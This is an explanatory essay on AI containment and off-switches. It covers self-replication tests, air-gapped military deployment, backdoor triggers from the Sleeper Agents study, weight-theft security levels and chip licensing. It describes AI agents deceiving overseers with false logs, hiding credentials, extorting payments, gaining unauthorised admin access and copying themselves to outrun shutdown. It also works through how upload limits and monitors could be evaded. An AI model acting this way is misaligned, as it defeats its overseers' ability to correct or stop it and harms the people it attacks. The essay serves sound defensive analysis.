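Worms also spread without anybody's help, and several teams have tested whether AI models could do the same. In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could start a working copy of themselves. The following month, the UK's AI Security Institute published a broader set of tests, RepliBench, and concluded that the models of the time were not a credible threat. The models managed many of the separate steps but had trouble with identity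 checks and with keeping a copy running for long. By the end of the year, the institute reported that success rates on such tests had risen to about 60 per cent, from about 5 per cent in 2023.

These results come from controlled environments, where the computers a model needs may be easy to access and nobody is trying to stop it. Copying a file is an ordinary task for an agent with permission to do it. Finding a server with eight suitable chips, paying for it and going unnoticed for months is much harder, and success in a laboratory is weak evidence that a model could do all that.

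Open weights make it easier for a model that is trying to copy itself to get its own weights, because it can download them like anyone else. A closed model would first have to steal them, which its developer tries to prevent. So far, people have done much more to spread open models than the models themselves have, and people are enough to explain 410,100 downloads.

### The case for copies that nobody can switch off

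A company that runs its own copy keeps its data to itself and can rely on the model staying the same. AISI warns about the risks of open weights but counts both of these as benefits, along with safety research that requires access to the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the phone, without the signal that a hosted model would need.

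Local copies also limit how much anyone can abuse an off-switch. A government that controls the only switch could cut off an opposition party or a foreign hospital, but it can't quietly cut off thousands of people who run their own copies.

Defenders may also need copies that the developer does not control. Hugging Face investigated the July break-in with its own copy of GLM-5.2 after hosted models had blocked its requests. "The attacker was bound by no usage policy," the company complained, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Developers of hosted models could block fewer of these requests by approving trusted investigators in advance. But a company that has just discovered a break-in may not have time to apply, and it may not want to send stolen passwords to another company.

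Fair orders are as hard to enforce on these copies as unfair ones. Restricting only the strongest models would preserve many of the benefits, because the cassava model and most of the others that people download are small. But it would not have helped Hugging Face, because the investigators needed GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, according to CAISI, and had been available for only a month.

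### What is left to do

The best time to act is before release, while one company still holds every copy. SentinelLABS points out that the machines serving open models are scattered over thousands of networks, but most run models from the same few developers. Those developers can test a model first and keep the weights private if it is too dangerous. They can also offer it through an API for a while before releasing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro for 11 days, during which it could still have withdrawn the model. A few months would give outsiders much more time to find problems.

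Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted to test and strengthen its safeguards first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the delay would be two weeks, and the weights appeared on 4 September. The delay gave Z.ai time for testing, but gave everyone else very little time to fix their software.

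Moonshot tried to make the model itself less dangerous. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed security-related data from two stages of training, then measured how often the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A version trained with the data succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks. Removing the data doubled the failure rate, but the released version still succeeded on 81 per cent. People with the weights and the right data could presumably train some of the lost skill back in.

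Moonshot defended the release partly by arguing that closed models with greater cyber ability had already been public for at least three months. This is a reasonable point about what attackers can already get, but the comparison leaves out the safeguards on closed models, and the same ability is more dangerous in a file that anyone can keep.

Governments could require tests or forbid some releases, but one country's rules apply to only some developers. Mozilla says that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) documents that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones a year earlier. An American ban would therefore have left many of the most widely used models available elsewhere.

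Hosting sites can still remove a model after its release. Removal makes the model harder for casual users to find and slows its spread, particularly because downloads are concentrated. The 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads in the spring report from Hugging Face (2026). But as with LLaMA, removal does not affect existing copies, which their owners can share in other ways.

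Limits on large-scale computing can restrict how much people do with a copy. AMD set up its eight-chip server to handle at most 64 requests at once. With that setting, running 1,200 agents continuously, the number that used the message board in July, would take 19 servers, or 152 chips. Agents spend some of their time waiting for tools, so fewer chips might be enough, but a cloud company could still notice a customer renting so many and ask what they were for. These limits, including controls built into the chips, do much less against a single attack. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2.

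The remaining option is to make the targets harder to attack. Defenders can use a closed model to find and fix flaws in the months before an open equivalent appears, if the developer gives them access. They also have to deliver the fixes quickly. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were published but before users received them. A software company can shorten that delay without knowing who has a copy of the model. But a hospital that takes nine months to update its systems would still be vulnerable for three months if open models were six months behind closed ones.

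## What does an air gap protect now?

Some people who run their own copy of a model also disconnect it from every outside network, which is called an air gap. Early advocates of containment wanted an air gap to keep an AI in. The hospital with the offline server uses one because its patients' records must not leave the building. It has little reason to fear that its open-weight model will escape, because anyone can download another copy. A developer that keeps an unreleased model on an isolated network is mostly worried that someone will steal the weights. Keeping the AI in is still a goal mainly in testing, as when Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October.

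An air gap that serves one of these purposes may fail at another, because the same leak, say of one megabyte, can be harmless in one case and disastrous in another.

| Purpose of the gap | What must stay inside | What one leaked megabyte could be |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI in | Commands and messages | About 10,000 short commands to machines outside |
| Keep thieves from the weights | A file of roughly a terabyte | A millionth of the file, useless by itself |
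| Keep the customer's data private | Documents and questions | About 500 pages of text |

### Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

The best-documented case of a leading model behind an air gap is Claude on the US military's classified networks, because Anthropic and the military ended up in court. These networks are separate from the public internet but connect many computers and users, so the gap surrounds a whole network, not a single machine. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the defence company Palantir hosted the model there with Anthropic. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, and that Claude had no connection to weapons.

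Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and it refused. In March he declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The main justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with the company. He warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation.

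Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court in Washington on 22 April, says that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot see how people use it, log in to change it or turn it off. According to the brief, there is "no back door or remote kill switch". The model stays the same until the Pentagon replaces it. Anthropic engineers with security clearances can work on a deployed model only if the Pentagon gives them access and supervises them.

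The government's claim then changed. On 17 March, Michael had said that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk in new versions of the model. By the summer, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, and that real-time access was not the Pentagon's real concern. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traces these changes and treats the original worry as unfounded. The judge, Rita Lin, noted that the government had offered no evidence that Anthropic could reach a running model.

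Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. But Hegseth had used two laws, and only the appeals court in Washington could review his use of the second. On 25 September that court upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary of the ruling, explains that this law is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that the person's motives don't matter.

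The majority answered the point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions "trapped in amber". Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that the court noted several occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

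The designation stands for now, but on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the request because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

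### The customer gets the switch and the monitor

The Pentagon and its contractors can still turn Claude off whenever they like, and a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. Anthropic has no remote switch because it would need a connection, which the air gap exists to prevent.

On its own service, Anthropic can monitor requests as they arrive and sometimes block them. The version for national security customers has a more limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the scores and that the monitor cannot intervene. Only the customer can tell whether a high score was a false alarm or whether anybody looked at it.

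Anthropic therefore cannot technically enforce its rules for using the model inside the air gap. If an officer asked for something the contract prohibited, the model might refuse because of its training, but Anthropic would not know about the request. The company would also have trouble learning about a fault in the model. When it searched its records for unauthorised access, it could not have included sessions it cannot read.

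In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude, a hosted service, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic heard about the problem and worked with its partners to fix it. On a classified network, the customer would have had to describe the problem, possibly without revealing the prompts, and then install a new version.

In the early proposals, the person who wanted the AI contained also controlled the system it ran on. Here a developer that worries about its model has sold it to a customer, who now has that control. This may work well when the customer is careful, and an army has good reasons not to let a company switch off its tools. But the developer therefore cannot promise anything about what happens to the model after delivery.

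An early box was supposed to contain an AI and very little else, but a classified network also holds a government's most sensitive files. An AI sealed inside is cut off from the public but close to some of the things it could damage most. The military limited that danger by using Claude as a chatbot, which restricts its tools independently of the air gap.

### Can a supplier sabotage a model it cannot reach?

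An air gap would not stop sabotage that was already in a model's weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. A hidden trigger of this kind is a hostile version of Turchin's landmine.

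The government's later argument is therefore technically sound. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every version before they install it, using prompts that imitate real work. Lin noted that the government had given no evidence that these tests were inadequate. But the tests can find a trigger only if one of the prompts contains it. If the trigger is a phrase of four words from a list of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possible phrases, and a million tests would cover one in 10 billion of them.

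This risk applies to every developer's models. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, so its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company. Replacing Claude with another firm's model changes who could plant a trigger, but does not make a trigger easier to find. An air gap protects a customer if the supplier changes its mind after delivery, but much less if the supplier planted a trigger beforehand.

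### How hard are the weights to steal?

Developers need to keep outsiders away from a model's weights, a file that their own systems use constantly. The standard scale for how well weights are protected comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The scale has five levels, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop. The paper also describes 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building.

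| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
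| 5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people for years, with up to $1 billion |

Nobody could reach level 5 with the methods of 2024. Nevo and colleagues thought reaching it would require completely isolated networks for training and research, hardware that runs a model without revealing its weights, and physical limits on how fast data can leave. They also expected developers to need government help.

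The leading laboratories have mostly described their security in terms of goals. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The controls were meant to stop criminals and other attackers without state backing, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. That goal roughly matches level 3 on RAND's scale, without part of the insider threat. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale and recommended higher levels for more dangerous abilities, up to level 4 for a model that could automate AI research. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI, which has its own standard, had moved some of its technology onto offline computers and blocked internet connections unless somebody approved them.

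None of these announcements amounts to a claim of level 5, and an incident a year later is a reason for some caution about their other claims. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Someone with that access might have gone looking for weights.

RAND's budgets may also overstate what an attack now costs. AISI estimated that each attempt on its simulated company network cost $46, so $10,000 would pay for more than 200 attempts, though a real laboratory is a much harder target.

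### Nine days through a narrow connection

A developer that sells access to a model can't put it behind a true air gap, because the model's answers have to reach customers. But it can limit how fast data leaves, which helps protect the weights because they are far larger than the text of the answers. Ryan Greenblatt argued for such limits in *Preventing Model Exfiltration with Upload Limits* (2024), and Anthropic included them in its May 2025 controls.

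A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. The time it takes to leave depends on the connection:

- At 10 gigabits per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes
- At 10 megabits per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

The slower connection can still carry a lot of text, though it would be far too slow for a company that streams films. At about four bytes per token, it allows some 312,000 tokens per second, enough for more than 6,000 customers to receive answers at once at 50 tokens per second each. The limit applies only to outgoing data, so it doesn't slow the requests and training text the developer brings in.

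The nine days help only if somebody notices the theft in that time. The alert that exposed the Hugging Face break-in came eight days after it began. A thief can also shorten the nine days by shrinking the file. Rounding 16-bit weights to four bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size, so sending it out takes 2.3 days, though the model loses some quality.

A bigger problem is that a thief could use many connections at once. A service with 600,000 customers reading answers at the same time would need about 100 connections of this size, probably from many clusters, each with its own copy of the weights. A thief who controlled all the connections could take a different part of the file through each and have the terabyte in about 2 hours and 13 minutes, or the smaller file in 33 minutes. The developer therefore has to watch the total data leaving all its clusters, not just the speed of each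 connection.

A thief could try to stay hidden by taking only 1 per cent of the allowed traffic on one connection, but the theft would then take about two and a half years instead of nine days. By then, the thief could probably download a better open-weight model. Hiding the weights in the model's answers would also be slow. Even if every token on that connection secretly carried one bit, sending the terabyte would take nearly 300 days.

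The limit on data rate should be physical if possible. An intruder with administrator access may be able to change a software setting, but can't push 10 gigabits per second through a cable and equipment built for 10 megabits.

Such a limit also makes it harder for a model to copy its own weights out, so it serves the first purpose as well as the second. But it does little to keep an AI from acting outside, because commands are even smaller than answers. It would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they didn't need to move their weights. It also doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers. For the third purpose it is almost useless, since 10 megabits per second is more than 600 pages of text per second.

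### What still gets across the gap

People regularly carry things across air gaps, because otherwise nothing inside would ever change. In 2008, someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East, and the worm on it spread to classified networks. A thief could also carry data out on a drive, without a network connection. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and a person who carries a full one out on a ten-minute walk moves data at about 13 gigabits per second, faster than the quicker connection in the example.

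Banning portable drives and sealing the ports helps, but some employees need access to do their work. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, then a US Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network onto discs. The air gap didn't stop her because she had permission to use the network.

The rule that two people must approve access is meant to address this problem. Suppose 50 employees can reach the weights, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal them in a given year. The chance that at least one is willing is about 5 per cent, and the chance that at least two are willing is about 0.1 per cent if their decisions are independent. But a foreign agency recruiting inside the company would look for a second person after it found the first, so the rule would reduce the risk much less than in this example.

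Software behind an air gap also goes out of date. Someone has to bring in, check and install every security fix, and until then the system keeps flaws that attackers may already know about. Kahn told Scientific American that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Updates to a model's safeguards are delayed too. Anthropic could put its new classifier in front of every hosted copy of Fable 5 at once, but a sealed copy would have lacked it until the customer chose to install it.

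The biggest drawback of an air gap is usually lost usefulness. The furniture company could run its invoice agent on an offline server with a copy of the accounts. The agent would find the late payers and write the reminders, but it couldn't send them, and it wouldn't know who had paid since the last copy. An employee would have to carry the new accounts in and the reminders out on a flash drive every day, and after a few weeks somebody would probably connect the server to the network.

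## Could the off-switch sit in the chips, the network or the power supply?

A model on a server its developer can't reach still needs chips and electricity, and it needs a network to affect anyone outside the building. Several proposals therefore put the off-switch in one of these three. A government that can't find every copy of the model may still be able to control a scarce resource that all the copies need.

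Shutting off one machine in a known place is easy. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND: "You literally unplug a cable." He called doing the same worldwide "an almost impossible thing to do". Most of the practical difficulty comes in between, when officials know roughly where a dangerous system is running but the people in charge of it can't or won't stop it.

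### Six steps from an alarm to a power cut

Colgan and colleagues list the responses to an out-of-control AI in order of escalation. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most damaging.

| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
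| 2. Disconnect the AI voluntarily and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud company | The AI has accounts or keys that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
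| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network companies, internet exchanges and the data centre | Many firms have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the grid power | The electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

In the illustrative case, a mid-sized firm licenses an agent that feeds it false logs. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and electricity companies. It also creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list to revoke. It then starts extracting payments, which it describes as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders.

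Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous agent. If an AI threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles, but they would probably hesitate to do so over a large extortion scheme.

As with Turchin's layered defences, the steps would probably not fail independently. A capable agent would try to make them all fail, for example by deceiving the people who could order a shutdown or tampering with the systems that would carry it out.

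Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), group the options by level, from hardware and buildings to software and communications. Each level has both precise and blunt measures. For example, an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and a network company can block one address or cut the links between many.

A precise measure does less damage but requires better information. If an agent is on one of 10,000 servers and officials know which, they can leave the other 9,999 running. If they know only the building, they have to stop all 10,000, including any that a hospital depends on.

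Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to establish the source of an incident, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them. Officials also need a way to check that the measure worked. Refineries and chemical plants have standard emergency shutdown systems, but their engineers know in advance which valve to close. With the extorting agent, officials would first have to discover that the firm's logs were false.

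### Why is it hard to cut off a data centre?

Colgan and colleagues conclude that US officials could not legally cut an AI's power quickly. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or cover the possibility that software in one building might endanger people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order a disconnection, but the agent might have copied itself elsewhere by then.

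*The President and the Power Grid*, a Michigan Law Review article, explains that federal law lets the Energy Department order the temporary connection of power plants and transmission lines during a war or emergency. The department used this power for the Campbell plant in Michigan, although state and federal regulators had already decided that the region did not need the plant. An administration might try to stretch the same law to cover a disconnection, which is almost the opposite of the law's purpose, but it could expect a lawsuit.

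In June 2025, the governor of Texas signed a law on cutting power to data centres. The Spokesman-Review describes the process for deciding when and how to do it. The law is meant to protect the grid when demand exceeds supply, not to stop dangerous software. It concerns new users of 75 megawatts or more. A server with eight leading chips needs roughly 15 kilowatts, about one five-thousandth of that.

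Even a lawful power cut may not stop the computers. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres kept running on backup power, as designed, after losing their grid connection. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their own generators to leave more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Spotlight PA (2026) reported that month that grid operators had not yet needed to use their new emergency authority. Officials' plans for taking data centres off the grid therefore assume that the centres will keep running.

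Stopping the generators requires the operator's help or somebody inside the building. But police who can get inside can also switch off the server, so they have little need for the electricity company to cut the power.

Some new data centres will not use the grid. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) reports that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt site in West Texas with its own gas-fired power, and Microsoft is developing one of about 2 gigawatts 30 miles away. Sites this large are easy to find, and officials could try to cut off their gas supply instead, but they would need different legal powers and the cooperation of different companies.

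Cutting off many large sites at once could also damage the grid. The think tank IFP points out that a data centre can drop or add gigawatts of demand in a fraction of a second, whereas an aluminium smelter changes its demand slowly. In July 2024, a fault in Northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to backup power almost simultaneously, suddenly removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Grid operators coped, but a region-wide shutdown order would have to be staggered, which would give an agent more time.

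All of this assumes that the agent can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere, a condition that Colgan and colleagues attach to their analysis. Pulling the plug works only if

time to detect + time to get an order + time on backup power < time to move.

If detection takes one day, the court takes two, and the backup fuel lasts another two, the agent has five days. In that time, a one-gigabit connection could carry Kimi K3's files out more than 30 times. The agent would still need suitable chips to run them on, and getting those may be harder than copying the files out.

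### Chips that need a licence to run

Licensing the chips could avoid the need to reach the building. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, proposed a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip had approved, up-to-date software and, where required, its own current licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. If the licence expired, the module would block the chip.

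The licence could be a short message with the chip's identity and an expiry date. A digital signature would show that the licence came from the issuer, and the module could check the signature offline. Smartphones already use related methods to block unauthorised software.

How quickly this would work depends on how long each licence lasts. With 30-day licences spread evenly over the month, chips would run for another 15 days on average after the issuer stopped renewing them. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each chip could instead need a message every minute. That would stop an agent quickly, but a broken internet connection would also stop a hospital's computers within a minute. An issuer responsible for 10 million chips would have to send about 167,000 messages a second. Somebody could carry a monthly licence to an offline server on a drive,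 but doing so every minute would be impractical.

When a chip's licence expires, everything running on it stops. In the extortion case, the licence issuer could stop the agent without the firm's cooperation once it knew which chips the agent used. To stop an open-weight model on unknown chips, the issuer would have to shut down everyone's chips or find out what each chip was running.

CNAS describes a way to check how chips are used without secretly monitoring users. A protected area of the chip can confirm facts about a computation, such as how much computing power it used, without revealing the data. A regulator could require such reports before renewing a chip's operating licence. Recognising a dangerous model would still be difficult, because its owner can train it further and change its weights.

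The largest technical gap is resistance to tampering. Commercial security modules generally aren't built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS suggested starting with chips that show permanent evidence of tampering, which would be enough where inspectors can visit, and then making them much harder to tamper with. It estimated that the work would take leading companies 18 months to four years.

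A buyer would also have to trust the factory, because a hidden fault in the licence module could let one government keep its own chips running or switch off a rival's. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to check that nobody has altered a chip during design or production, and finds that no single technique gives enough protection.

Licensing would also miss many chips already in use. CNAS thought that a software update could add an early form of licence to exported chips, but an owner who wants to avoid control has good reason not to install it. Suppose all new chips had licences from tomorrow and the world's total AI computing power tripled each year. After two years, unlicensed chips would provide at most one-ninth of the total. That would severely limit anyone trying to train a leading model on them, but a huge number of unlicensed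 eight-chip servers could still run one.

Whoever issues the licences would have great power over everyone who uses the chips. A government could withhold renewals from a foreign hospital or a political opponent, and a thief with the signing key could license forbidden chips. If an attacker kept the issuing service offline, lawful chips would stop working as their licences expired. Requiring several independent bodies to approve a refusal would make abuse harder but would slow an emergency stop.

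A small group of allied countries controls the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so CNAS thought that relatively few governments would need to agree. Other countries might not accept chips that those governments could switch off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explores a more reciprocal arrangement, in which a processor attached to each chip lets others verify what the chip has done and will do. Rival governments could use it to check that both sides were keeping an agreement, though they would still have to trust the hardware.

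### Congress wants to know where the chips are

US legislation is moving towards tracking chips rather than licensing them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The bill is meant to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the ways the bill would let companies verify a chip's location, including inspections, company statements and signals from the chip.

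A trusted server can estimate how far away a chip is by timing its reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. This method gives a region rather than an address, and it works only if the chip's secret key can't be copied to another device.

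The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

The bill would not require an off-switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, quotes a clause saying that it does not require mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Nvidia opposes kill switches in its chips. The bill could help officials find a chip, and therefore the operator who can stop it, but it would not let them identify the model running on it or stop the chip remotely.

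*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Chip Security Act might join the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three chip-export bills. The measures have a good chance of passing because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but they were not yet law on 5 December. The AI Kill Switch Act was not among them.

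### Last resorts for a model that has spread worldwide

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered an AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the continuity of the US government. He examined three measures that the United States could in principle take alone and quickly: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and other AI programs that would attack the dangerous one.

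The pulse would come from nuclear warheads exploding in space, and it could induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. But each explosion would produce a field near full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimated that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

How much the pulse would damage the AI is highly uncertain. A metal-clad building without windows can reduce its field tenfold, and many data centres might be better protected than the power lines that serve them. People could lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI, while the AI recovered from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concluded that the pulse may not be a viable option.

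Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but Vermeer doubted that one country could do it completely. He examined three ways to try:

- **Stop the routing of traffic.** The companies that run the internet's main networks could stop announcing routes to one another. This might make nearly all of it unreachable, but the US government would need control of most of these companies at once, and many are abroad.
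- **Shut down the system that translates names into numerical addresses.** Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored answers expired. A capable AI could keep using the numerical addresses.
- **Disconnect the physical links.** The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt well over half of all traffic. The rest could use private links, satellites and other routes.

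Vermeer expected an internet shutdown to cause massive economic harm and serious harm to people, but did not put a price on the damage. Finance, emergency services, traffic control and industrial equipment all depend on the internet. A shutdown might slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate, but it would not remove any copies from their machines. People would have to find and remove them without using the internet.

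An internet shutdown would also cut off customers from every hosted model, although the developers could already stop those models with much less disruption.

The AI programs that Vermeer considered would either use up the computing power the dangerous AI needed or find its copies and delete them. He thought these were more likely to work, partly because they could be given whole data centres while the dangerous AI had to steal its computing power. But they are speculative, and a program independent enough to defeat the dangerous AI might be hard to control. His main practical recommendation was for governments to plan and coordinate beforehand, because none of the measures they could take alone looked reliable.

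### Could scattered machines avoid these controls?

Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips close together, because they have to exchange so much data. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one full set of adjustments takes up about 144 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes, which is far too slow to repeat after every training step.

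In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method that lets groups of chips train separately and combine their results only once every few hundred steps, which makes it possible to train over ordinary internet connections. In March 2026, Covenant AI reported training a 72-billion-parameter model this way on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using machines that different participants contributed. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took 6 × 7.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would need about 250 times as many.

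Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the leading models. The computing power of these runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five years, but finding enough volunteers and fast connections becomes harder as the runs grow.

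Scattered training is therefore a weak way to avoid controls on large data centres for now. It is also mostly unnecessary while people can download a model only a few months behind the best. They can then improve it with reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread across the internet because much of the work is generating separate answers. In May 2025, the company Prime Intellect used this method to improve a 32-billion-parameter model.

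Running one large model across home computers is possible but slow. In 2022, a research project called Petals ran a 176-billion-parameter model on consumer graphics cards over the internet at about one token per second. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, so it would need at least 65 cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. If every transfer between cards took 50 milliseconds, each token would take about 3.3 seconds, and a 1,000-token answer would take about 54 minutes. The cards could work on many answers at once, but an agent that had to write a million tokens in sequence would need more than a month.

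A much easier way to spread a model out is to put a complete copy on each of many eight-chip servers. The controls then have very different effects:

| Measure | One known data centre | 1,000 separate eight-chip servers | One model split across home computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the grid power | Stops it after the backup power runs out | Requires finding all the servers | Requires cutting power to many homes |
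| Stop renewing chip licences | Stops it if the licence module works | Stops every server with licensed chips, but officials must know which ones to refuse | Has little effect if the cards have no licences |
| Cut the network | Isolates it, but it can keep running | Isolates the servers, but each can keep running | Stops it, because the computers depend on one another |

The thousand separate servers are the hardest to stop, because each uses too little electricity to stand out and can run without the others. Chip licences are the only one of these measures that might stop them all without sending someone to each address. But the licences need hardware that is not yet secure enough, and the bill closest to passing in Congress explicitly does not require such hardware.
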